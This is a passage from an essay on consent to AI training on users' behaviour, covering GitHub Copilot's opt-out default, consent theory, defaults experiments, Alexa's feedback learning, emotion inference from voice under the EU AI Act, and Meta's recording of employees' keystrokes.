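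A developer who justifies recording users by the benefit to them should also test each signal separately and stop recording those that don't help. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, adding gaze data to the mouse data reduced the improvement. On that evidence, benefit to users doesn't justify turning on the webcam.

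## GitHub Copilot's opt-out default and informed consent

A company that can show users benefit from training on their behaviour must still decide whether to ask them first. On 25 March 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on what individual users do with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Many developers objected that this was not consent. They were mostly right, but explaining why, and what would have been better, requires some theory.

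### What GitHub changed

In its announcement, GitHub listed seven kinds of "interaction data" that it may use:

- suggestions that the user accepted or modified
- whatever the user sends to Copilot, including code shown to the model
- the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation that the user writes
- file names, the structure of the repository (the store that holds a project's code) and "navigation patterns"
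- interactions with features such as chat
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Of these, only the ratings are explicit feedback.

The change applied to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. By November 2026, Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also listed a plan called Max. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt because their contracts prohibit such training. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reported that students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also exempt. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but not with other AI companies for their own training. GitHub told users it may keep the data for up to five years, according to The New Stack's *GitHub will train AI models on your Copilot data* (2026).

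GitHub may train on code that Copilot processes when someone uses it in a private repository, but it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is merely stored.

A user can opt out by disabling "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" in the Copilot settings, and she keeps every feature. People who had already opted out of an earlier form of data collection did not have to opt out again. GitHub stops using her data for training from the day she opts out, but this does not undo any training it has already done.

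GitHub's main reason was that training on real use makes models better. It had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and reported that users then accepted more suggestions in several languages. It gave no figures, and acceptance is as weak a measure of benefit as Cursor's count of edits that users keep. GitHub also pointed out that other companies do the same.

In the blog post *Opt out is not consent* (2026), the investor Brad Feld replies that this is "not a defense" but an indictment of the industry. He complains that GitHub's email had no direct link to the setting, and that individuals who pay for Pro get weaker protection than companies. According to heise online, other users told GitHub that they wanted to opt out for only some repositories, or to get a discount in return for their data. Some were more favourable, including a commenter quoted by The New Stack who appreciated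 that GitHub had put up a banner when most companies would have made the change as quietly as possible.

### What Cursor and ChatGPT tell their users

Cursor, the code editor whose training loop rewards edits that users keep, has a setting called Privacy Mode, and new users choose whether to turn it on (Martisiute, 2026, *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*). If it is off, Cursor may train on "codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets, and other code data and actions", according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

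OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A user can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting and keep her chat history. But if she later gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. She means to judge one reply, and may well not realise that she is also sharing the rest of the conversation for training. OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they opt in, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026).

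| | Copilot | Cursor | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on individuals' data | On unless they opt out | User chooses at sign-up | On unless they opt out |
| Training on business customers' data | Prohibited by contract | Off by default for teams | Off by default |
| Behaviour the company names | Accepted or modified suggestions, navigation patterns | "Editor actions" | "The actions you take" |
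| Pauses or deleted drafts | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Other chatbots have similar defaults. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, existing users eventually had to answer a pop-up to keep using the service, but The Verge reported that the pop-up's switch was already set to allow training.

None of the three companies in the table mentions hesitation, pauses or deleted text in these descriptions. Phrases like "editor actions" are broad enough to include a deletion or a ten-second wait, and a user could read them without thinking of either, though the wording doesn't show that the companies collect this data.

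It is also unclear whether the opt-outs cover such signals. In OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), "Content" means what people type or upload, while "Usage Data" includes the features they use and the actions they take. OpenAI describes its training opt-out as a choice about Content. GitHub's terms of service have a similar gap, because the opt-out covers "Inputs", meaning content or context provided to an AI feature, and "Outputs", meaning what the feature generates. Deleting a suggestion is not clearly either. GitHub promised in its announcement not to use any interaction data from people who opt out, so this may only be loose drafting, but the terms as written give users less protection than the announcement promised.

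All three companies name the events they record without saying what they infer from them. GitHub tells Copilot users that it records whether they modified a suggestion, but not whether it treats the change as a complaint. Cursor has explained in some detail how it turns reactions into rewards, but it did so in its engineers' blog posts, which few people will read before choosing a privacy setting.

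### Consent as authorisation

The standard account of informed consent comes from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two things that people mean by the term. One is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signed hospital form. The other is autonomous authorisation, which has four elements:

1. The person substantially understands what she is agreeing to.
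2. Other people do not substantially control her decision.
3. She acts intentionally.
4. She authorises someone to do something.

Understanding and freedom from control are matters of degree and need not be complete, but an act is either intentional or not. Authorising an act means taking responsibility for it and giving someone else the right to carry it out, which is more than going along with it. Either kind of consent can occur without the other. A patient may sign a form she hasn't understood, and a thoughtful fifteen-year-old may authorise an operation without having the legal power to consent to it.

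Copilot's default setting can stay on for different reasons. One user reads GitHub's email and leaves the setting on because she wants better suggestions. Another means to turn it off and forgets. A third never sees the email because it went to her spam folder. GitHub's records show the same unchanged setting for all three, but at most the first has authorised anything.

Silence can be consent. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on a different day and asks if there are any objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons thinks this works only if people know that they are being asked and that silence will count as a yes. They must also have a reasonable amount of time and an easy way to object, and face no terrible consequences if they do.

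GitHub did fairly well on most of these conditions. It gave a month's notice, the opt-out setting takes a minute to find, and refusing carries no penalty. But it didn't meet the first condition for anyone who missed the announcement, and it can't tell who those people are. Its terms make this worse by treating continued use as agreement to important changes 30 days after GitHub has sent an email or merely posted a notice on its website. Users who never saw the notice can't be said to have agreed to the change.

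GitHub's announcement said "Should you decide to participate" and thanked people who "choose to help", although participating required no decision. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) is more exact about Europe, giving legitimate interests as GitHub's legal basis for AI development in the European Economic Area and the UK. That basis does not require consent, so in Europe, at least, GitHub can accept Feld's claim that opting out is not consent and still argue that the training is legitimate.

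### Consent as a waiver

Faden and Beauchamp's standard may seem too demanding for software. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill propose a different account of consent in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). On their account, people have claims against others, such as claims not to be cut open, deceived or spied on. Consent waives a particular claim for a particular purpose and leaves the rest in place. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed waives her claim not to be cut open, but only for this surgical team and this operation.

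On this account, consent requires people to understand how the proposed act departs from what they are otherwise entitled to expect. It doesn't have to be fully explicit, and it never could be, since any procedure can be described in more detail. GitHub therefore doesn't need to explain how a weight update works, but it does need to explain that code in a private repository may end up in training data, which most people would not expect. GitHub disclosed this prominently.

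Manson and O'Neill are stricter in another respect. They point out that people consent to an act under a particular description, which doesn't mean they consent to it under every other true description or to everything that follows from it. For example, a patient who gives blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to a genetic test on the same vial. Similarly, a programmer who is happy for GitHub to learn from her navigation patterns which files belong together has not agreed to let it work out that she is lost in her own company's code. Rumbold and Wilson reason in much the same way about inference.

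Programmers can also waive only their own claims, and they often work on code that belongs to an employer or client. Leaving the training setting on does not give GitHub permission from either. In response, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal Copilot plans on university code unless the user has disabled training and obtained written approval.

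### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute over treating terms of use as consent began in June 2014, when Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the News Feed, its selection of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook showed some people fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. For the control groups, it left out posts at random.

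People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny. The first group used about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

Nobody had asked these people whether they wanted to take part. The researchers wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user agrees to when opening an account, and described this agreement as "constituting informed consent for this research". Forbes then reported that the policy did not mention research in January 2012, and that Facebook added the word four months later.

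The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern about the paper but did not retract it. It explained that Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had not required an ethics review because Facebook had collected the data itself. It added that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research. The editor was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

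Michelle Meyer and other ethicists defended the experiment in *Nature*. They argued that Facebook already filters everyone's feed without anyone knowing how this affects them, so it would be strange to object only when the company tries to find out. This is a reasonable defence of running the experiment, but it does little to show that users consented. The researchers would have had a better case if they had argued that consent was unnecessary.

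GitHub treated its users much better than this. It told them beforehand, listed the data and let them refuse, and it does not manipulate anyone's mood. But its terms also treat people's acceptance of an agreement, which they need to use the service, as permission for something many of them have never thought about.

### Why a better notice may not be enough

GitHub could have written to its users more clearly, but Daniel Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that clearer notices help less than one might hope. People seldom read privacy notices, and often misunderstand them when they do. Even a well-informed and perfectly rational person would have trouble, because too many companies want her data and because the harm often comes from combining pieces of it years later, which she can't assess when she agrees. Solove's dilemma is that consent does not give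 people real control, but banning the uses lawmakers consider harmful would override people who want to agree.

AI services illustrate the problem of scale. OpenAI alone has separate training controls for ChatGPT conversations, voice, its video service Sora and the environments of its coding agent Codex. Between 30 June and 27 July 2026, the privacy company DeleteMe published at least ten guides to the settings of different AI services. Martisiute, who explains privacy settings for a living, admits in her guide to Cursor that she had allowed training by accident, which suggests that most users could make the same mistake.

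Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that a notice short enough to read has to leave out details that matter, while a complete one is too long to understand. A company also can't describe every use in advance, because people analyse large datasets partly to find patterns nobody expected, and the most important uses may not exist when the user agrees. GitHub's notice is open-ended in this way. GitHub told users that the list of products covered "may expand", and the purposes listed in its privacy statement (GitHub, 2026) include generating new information to derive people's "likely preferences or other characteristics". The statement's only example of this is working out someone's rough location from their IP address.

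Barocas and Nissenbaum still see a role for consent. Like Manson and O'Neill, they think it works in medicine because doctors' professional duties and hospitals' rules protect patients even when the consent form is vague. Users of coding assistants have far fewer protections of this kind.

### How much the default matters

Experiments on defaults give some idea of how many people would take part if GitHub asked first. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about other health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% agreed, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box not to be contacted. The wording changed along with the default, so the default may not explain the whole difference.

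In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined living in a place where people are donors only if they opt in, and 42% chose to be donors. In a second group, where the default was to be a donor, 82% remained one. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% said yes. A later meta-analysis of 58 studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) also found that defaults usually have a substantial effect, though its size varies a great deal.

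It is hard to treat a high participation rate under an opt-out default as evidence that users agree, or a low rate under an opt-in default as evidence that they object. Suppose that of 100 hypothetical Copilot users, 30 would agree to training if asked, 50 would refuse and 20 don't care, and that only one in five in each group ever opens the settings. Under an opt-out default, 10 of the 50 objectors opt out. The other 90 users take part, including 40 who would have refused if asked. Under an opt-in default, only 6 people take part, and GitHub loses the data of 24 others who would have agreed.

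An opt-out default makes the worse mistake, because it uses the data of 40 people who would have said no, whereas an opt-in default wrongly excludes 24 people, who lose very little. GitHub could avoid both mistakes by asking everyone once, with neither answer preselected, and not training on a person's data until they answer.

### The case for opting out

The best argument for GitHub's opt-out default is that it may produce more representative data. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and a model trained only on enthusiasts might serve beginners badly. Medical researchers have the same worry. Michelle Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their records, and found that those who agreed often differed from those who refused, for instance in age or income, but not in a consistent direction.

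However, GitHub's data are not representative either. They leave out businesses, students and teachers, as well as everyone careful enough to opt out. GitHub also reported improvements from training on data from Microsoft employees, who are not typical programmers. Quantity should not be a problem, since The New Stack reports over 26 million Copilot users, and 1% of them would be 260,000 people. If GitHub needs more beginners, it could invite a sample of them and pay them, much as Feld suggests offering more tokens or a discount.

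A related argument is that opting out is unfair, because people who refuse to contribute still benefit from the model that others' contributions improve. This would be more persuasive if it applied to everyone. Business customers will also get the better model, but GitHub doesn't ask them to contribute because they had the bargaining power to get an exemption written into their contracts. A commenter quoted by The New Stack points out that such exemptions are standard in business software. That explains the distinction, but it doesn't give individual subscribers a reason to accept it.

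GitHub can also say that refusing is easy, and journalists mostly agreed. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* called it "fairly straightforward". But agreeing could be just as easy, with a single click, so the small effort involved is at least as good a reason to ask users first as it is to include them by default.

Feld believes that GitHub chose the default because most people would say no if asked. If he is right, most of the data comes from people who would have refused, and if not, GitHub would lose little by asking. The remaining defence is that many users don't care either way and would rather not be interrupted. That may be true, and it would justify an opt-out default for something trivial, such as counting how often people open a menu. It is less plausible for private code, or for behaviour that people don't realise anyone is interpreting.

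### Agreeing to share what one doesn't notice

Suppose a developer does everything right and asks Ruth, the baker from the earlier example, whether it may learn from how she reacts to its drafts. She reads the question and says yes, but she doesn't know that she tends to go quiet for about ten seconds before she complains. It may seem that she can't authorise anyone to use a habit she is unaware of.

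But patients also agree to blood tests without knowing what is in their blood. Faden and Beauchamp require that the authorisation be intentional, not that the person intend or even know about everything it covers. Ruth can therefore authorise the use of reactions she doesn't notice, as long as she understands what kind of reaction the developer will record and what it will take the reaction to mean. "We measure how long you wait before replying, and use it to judge our answers" would be enough, but "usage data" would not, because she could agree to that without suspecting that it included her silences.

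Such permission, like consent to a blood test, also covers only a particular purpose. If the developer later discovers that long pauses predict depression, Ruth has not agreed to that use of her pauses, and the developer would have to ask again. Barocas and Nissenbaum's problem remains, but it becomes a reason to limit the original permission to uses the developer can describe.

Patients also usually hear the result, whereas Ruth never learns what the developer concluded from her pauses. She can't withhold a reaction she doesn't notice, so her only control is to switch off the whole category. The developer could give her more control by showing her a few examples from her own sessions, such as an eleven-second wait it had counted against a draft. She could then explain that she had gone to check the oven.

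## Sighs and tone of voice

When Ruth dictates, software can measure the pitch and loudness of her voice, how fast she speaks, where and how long she pauses, and whether she talks over the assistant's reply. It can also detect sounds such as sighs, laughs and coughs.

Older voice assistants lost most of the information in sighs and tone of voice because one program turned speech into text, a second identified the request, and a third read the reply aloud. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it said that the main model in its earlier voice mode couldn't observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers. GPT-4o processed the sound directly. Such a model can respond differently to a weary voice without a separate program labelling it as weary, so it is harder for a user or a regulator to tell what the model has inferred.

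### What Alexa learned from "stop"

Amazon was learning from people's reactions to its assistant, Alexa, well before this, using only their words and timing. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that corrects failed requests. For example, Alexa might hear a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons" and reply that it can't find the artist. Some people give up, while others repeat the request more clearly. The system learns from those who persist:

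1. It groups requests to the same device into sessions, in which no more than 45 seconds separate one request from the next.
2. It converts each request into a standard form, so that different wordings of the same request count together.
3. It marks a session as a failure if the person ended it with something like "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request. It marks almost every other session as a success.
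4. It calculates how often one request follows another and how often each leads to success, using three months of logs from millions of customers.

The system considers replacing request $s$ with request $t$ if

$$P(\text{success} \mid t)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P^{(n)}(t \mid s) > P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

where $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability that someone who starts with $s$ is saying $t$ after $n$ further requests. The left side is the chance that a person who starts with $s$ ends up satisfied with $t$, and the right side is the chance that $s$ works straight away. Suppose "maj and dragons" never works, 60 of every 100 people then ask for "imagine dragons", and 90% of those are satisfied. The left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0, so Alexa starts treating the first request as the second. This also helps the 40 people who gave up.

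Human annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and judged 93.4% of them accurate. In a live test, rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Some rewrites were still wrong. Alexa changed a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" to one for "Carter Four", perhaps because people had settled for "Carter Four" when they couldn't get "Carter Five" and the system treated their second choice as a correction.

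*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later paper from Amazon, found that once a system rewrites requests, people's reactions depend on the rewrites, and a system that ignores this makes more errors over time. A user who says "stop" may be reacting to the system's rewrite rather than to her own request.

The system updates a table of rewrites instead of a neural network's weights, but as with training, what it learns from one person affects others. Amazon did not ask users to confirm each rewrite, because Ponnusamy and colleagues considered the question itself an annoyance. The system also could not detect sighs, so someone who got the wrong song, sighed and put up with it counted as satisfied. This gives developers a good practical reason to want tone of voice as well.

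### The end of on-device processing

Some Echo owners could once keep their voice recordings out of Amazon's cloud by using a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process commands itself. Amazon ended the setting on 28 March 2025, saying that Alexa's new generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reported that Amazon would move affected users who did nothing to the "Don't save recordings" setting.

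Amazon said less than 0.03% of its customers had used the old setting. But according to the news agency UNB, the setting worked on only three Echo models, and for people in the United States who used Alexa in English. If Amazon counted all its customers, most could not have chosen it, so the low figure is weak evidence that people don't care where their recordings go.

Someone who wants a spoken answer may reasonably agree to have a recording sent to the cloud but not saved there. However, The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reported that choosing not to save recordings disables personalisation. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since a smart speaker can't recognise a voice without something to compare it with. Even so, Alexa users give up more by refusing than Copilot users, who keep every feature.

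Other companies ask before they keep or train on audio. Apple said in January 2025 that it keeps recordings of Siri requests only if users opt in to help improve the assistant. OpenAI said on its help pages in 2025 that it trained on audio from voice chats only if users chose to share it. These promises cover only recordings, but companies can learn from other data too. Amazon's 2019 system worked from text and timing, so deleting the audio would not have stopped it.

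### The good listener

A developer can argue that an assistant that learns from a user's sighs does what any attentive person does, and that an assistant that ignored them would be worse. A piano teacher who hears a pupil sigh may slow down or choose an easier piece. After twenty years, she teaches better because of the sighs she has heard, and she has never asked a pupil's permission to learn from them. Asking would be odd, and it might spoil the lessons by making pupils self-conscious about their breathing.

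This is a serious argument, and it applies to learning as well as reacting, since the teacher uses what she learned from one pupil to help the next. Answering it requires a morally relevant difference between the teacher and the developer.

One possible difference between the teacher and a developer is memory. The teacher remembers that beginners get tired of scales, but she soon forgets Ruth's sigh. A developer who keeps a recording can analyse it years later with a better model, for a purpose nobody had in mind when Ruth sighed. One who used the sigh to adjust the model slightly and then deleted the recording would be more like the teacher.

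Scale alone is not a good objection, because medicine has also learned from millions of patients, but it makes misunderstandings worse. If a teacher mistakes a pupil's asthma for boredom, the pupil can correct her at the next lesson. A developer who makes the same mistake may build it into a product that millions of people use, and no single user can correct it.

The purpose of listening matters too. The teacher listens to a pupil's sighs in order to teach that pupil, and what she learns for later pupils is a by-product. The pupil would have good reason to object if the teacher used the sighs to work out when the pupil was tired enough to agree to more lessons. So the argument doesn't justify every use of a sigh, even by a human listener, and a company that sells things through its assistant has more opportunities for this kind of misuse.

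The last two differences are reciprocity and awareness. A pupil can see when the teacher is losing patience and judge her in return, but Ruth learns nothing comparable about the people who trained her assistant. The pupil also knows that the teacher can hear her, whereas Ruth may believe that the microphone is used only for dictation.

These objections are much weaker when the assistant uses a sigh only within the session. If it responds to Ruth's sigh by offering a shorter draft and keeps no record afterward, a mistake affects only her, and the sigh serves the purpose she came with. The offer also shows her that the assistant detected something, and she can turn it down. Nobody needs to ask her permission beforehand, provided that the assistant uses the sigh only to help with her task and she can switch the feature off.

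Training is harder to justify, because Ruth sees no sign that it is happening and can't correct a misreading. Alexa's rewrites are about as close as training comes to the good listener. People had deliberately spoken to the device, the correction was usually what they wanted, and they benefited from it themselves. But Ruth didn't address her sigh to anyone, and it is less clear what she wanted changed.

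### How much a voice reveals

A good listener also has to interpret sighs correctly fairly often, but sighing is partly a reflex that reopens small air sacs in the lungs. The neuroscientist Jack Feldman, who helped trace the brain circuit behind sighing, puts the usual rate at about one sigh every five minutes.

Suppose 100 people each use an assistant for five minutes. They produce about 100 reflex sighs. If 20 of the people are annoyed and half of those sigh in annoyance, only 10 of the 110 sighs express annoyance. Reflex sighs are often quiet, so suppose the microphone misses three-quarters of them but detects all 10 annoyed ones. A developer who treated every detected sigh as a complaint would still be wrong about 25 of the 35, or more than two-thirds. The numbers of annoyed people and missed sighs are invented, but the developer would need the real ones before using sighs as labels.

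Tone of voice is more informative, though programs have often misread it. In a 2024 competition, teams built programs to sort clips of natural speech from podcasts into eight emotional categories. The winning system, described in *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), was right 37% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Newer models may well do better. But the correct answers came from people who had listened to the clips, so even a perfect score would show only that a program matches listeners' judgments of how someone sounds, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

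The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) criticise emotion recognition for limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues used similar terms in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces. In voices, limited reliability means annoyed people don't always sound annoyed. A lack of specificity means people also sound annoyed for other reasons, such as a cold. Limited generalisability means a pattern found in one group may not hold in another.

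Systems that judge emotion from tone of voice may be especially unreliable for people speaking a second language. Petri Laukka and Hillary Elfenbein (2021) combined 37 studies in which people judged emotions from voices across cultures. Listeners did better than chance with speakers from other cultures, but were more accurate with speakers from their own. A program trained mostly on one group's speech could easily have the same weakness. Someone speaking a second language may also pause to find a word or speak in a flatter tone, which a system could mistake for hesitation or boredom.

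The best evidence on people who stammer concerns speech recognition. Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple (2023) surveyed 61 people who stammer and found that voice assistants frequently cut them off or misunderstood them. The researchers then recorded commands and dictation from 91 people who stammer. They adjusted an existing system, which reduced its word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9% and made it cut people off 79% less often. The study didn't test emotion recognition, but a system that mistakes a block in someone's speech for the end of a sentence could also mistake it for reluctance or anxiety.

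Training on tone is riskier than using it within a session, because these errors would keep counting against the same people, as with the ten-second rule for code suggestions. But leaving people who stammer out of the training data would be a mistake. In the study by Lea and colleagues, the system improved because people who stammer had agreed to contribute their speech.

### Other people in the room

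When Ruth dictates to an AI assistant in her bakery, it may pick up a sigh from Imran, who works there, attribute it to her, and change the draft. If the developer trains on that sigh, Imran has contributed to a model he may never use. He never agreed to this, and Ruth can't consent for him.

Amazon's 2019 system defined a session by customer account, device and time, so its log could easily merge different people. If Ruth asked her speaker for a song and didn't get it, and her daughter asked for a different one half a minute later, the log could record both requests as one customer changing her mind.

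The piano teacher also overhears a parent in the next room, and nobody minds, partly because she can tell who is speaking and knows that the parent isn't talking to her. A developer can imitate this by making the system ignore every voice except the user's, but the system then needs to know what the user sounds like. Amazon's Halo wristband, sold from 2020 to 2023, had an optional feature that rated the wearer's tone of voice. Users first recorded a voice profile so that the feature would analyse only their speech. The phone processed the speech samples and then deleted them. This approach protected bystanders better than recording the whole room, but it required storing the wearer's voice profile.

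A voice profile doesn't help with people who never address the assistant but whose speech it records by accident. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit by people who said that Siri had activated unintentionally and recorded private conversations. The good-listener argument doesn't apply to accidental recordings, because nobody chose to activate the assistant.

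Ignoring other people's voices and discarding the sound is usually enough for in-session use. Training would require either their permission or a reliable way to remove them from the data. A notice in Ruth's app would not reach Imran, who has no reason to open it.

### The EU's ban at work and in education

EU law gives Imran some protection. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban covers selling such systems, putting them into service for this purpose, and using them. It exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

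The European Commission published guidelines on the ban on 4 February 2025. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. They interpret "workplace" broadly, to include virtual workplaces and recruitment, and an employer can't avoid the ban by claiming to detect an "attitude".

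The guidelines allow only narrow exceptions for medical and safety uses. A medical use has to be something like therapy with a certified medical device, and a safety use has to protect life or health, so preventing fraud doesn't count. The examples below come from the Future of Privacy Forum, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

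| Setting | Within the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centres | Tracking employees' anger by voice | Tracking customers' emotions by voice |
| Typing at work | Inferring emotions from keystrokes | Inferring emotions from what the text says |
| Education | Monitoring students' attention | Detecting emotions in an online language course |
| Health and safety | Monitoring stress or burnout | Detecting a pilot's fatigue |

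The ban exists mainly because employees and students depend on the people who would be monitoring them. That explains why call centres may analyse customers but not staff, since a customer can usually hang up. But an employer could rate each agent by how angry their callers sound, which would put much of the same pressure on agents without analysing their voices. Oddly, the ban would not apply if Imran's employer inferred his anger from the words of a message, but it would if the employer inferred the same anger from how hard and fast he typed.

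The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function. It is also unclear whether the ban covers moods, or intentions such as planning to resign.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left this ban, in point (f) of Article 5, unchanged, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They added two other bans to Article 5, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material.

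### What the law leaves open at home

Outside work and education, the AI Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give several examples that resemble a home assistant. One is a smartwatch that uses the wearer's voice and heart rate to infer moods and suggest improvements, which is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. Another is a game that records players' frustration so the developer can improve the game. Under the draft, AI companions may also be high-risk if their developers intend them to infer emotions from voice calls.

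Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. An assistant that concludes from a sigh that Ruth is annoyed is therefore probably in the category, while one that only waits longer when she pauses probably isn't. The Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, and the draft treats a call centre that measures customers' satisfaction from their voices as recognising emotions, so a developer probably couldn't avoid the category by recording the sigh in the training data as a zero that stands for "dissatisfied" without naming an emotion.

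The law is stricter here than the good-listener argument. It classes the smartwatch as high-risk even though only the wearer benefits, and it makes no general exception for in-session use. This is reasonable if the inferences are often wrong, but it could discourage developers from building more considerate assistants while leaving them free to train on the text of people's complaints.

The high-risk requirements have also not taken effect. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. A duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A dinner guest therefore can't count on the host for a warning, and the company that runs the assistant owes the guest one only if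 it counts as a deployer itself.

Data protection law already limits some of these practices. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing customers' and employees' emotions in recorded calls, without classifying the voice data as biometric data that needed special protection. Data protection law may therefore protect people the AI Act's ban does not cover, such as a customer on a call or someone sighing at home.

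The boundary between home and work is harder to draw. The Dutch data protection authority considers the ban to cover working from home. If Imran did the bakery's accounts at his kitchen table, the ban might apply to a smart speaker that inferred his mood, but only until he stopped working and started cooking.

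## Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes

The EU's workplace ban applies only to systems that infer emotions, but an employer can learn a great deal from its staff without doing so. In April 2026 Meta began recording how its American employees used their computers, so that AI agents could learn to do office work. The employees could not refuse. Two months later Meta suspended the programme, after an engineer found that anyone in the company could open data it had collected.

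### What Meta recorded and why

On 20 April Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees in a memo that he wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them. The next day a researcher in the company's AI division announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in another memo. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report based on both memos, describes software that captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta's models were bad at tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and the researcher wrote that employees could help them improve "simply by doing their daily work".

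Bosworth also wanted the agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Such interventions are implicit feedback of the kind Cursor collects. An employee who takes over a spreadsheet from an agent wants to finish the spreadsheet, but Meta would treat the takeover as a judgement of the agent.

The software covered more than 200 apps and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Internal documents that Reuters saw also mentioned the possible capture of emails, chats, browsing history, copied text and changes to code. Teaching a model about dropdown menus requires far less data than that. A complete keystroke log also includes text that employees typed and then deleted, such as a rude reply to a manager, unless the employer filters it out.

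Meta argued that agents need real examples of people using computers. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company would use the data only for training, not for performance assessments, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content". At a staff meeting on 30 April, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire instead. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta also pointed out that it could already access activity on company devices. But when employees accept that a security team may inspect their laptops after a break-in, that does not mean they accept the company using those laptops to learn how to do their jobs.

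Many employees feared that they were training AI to replace them. Meta was going to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, starting on 20 May. An employee who expected to be among them was spending her last month, without having been asked, providing examples of her work to a system that might replace her.

### Protest, pauses and a leak

When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He advised anyone worried about Gmail being recorded not to check personal email at work. The advice was sensible, but it doesn't help an employee whose manager writes to her about her sick leave.

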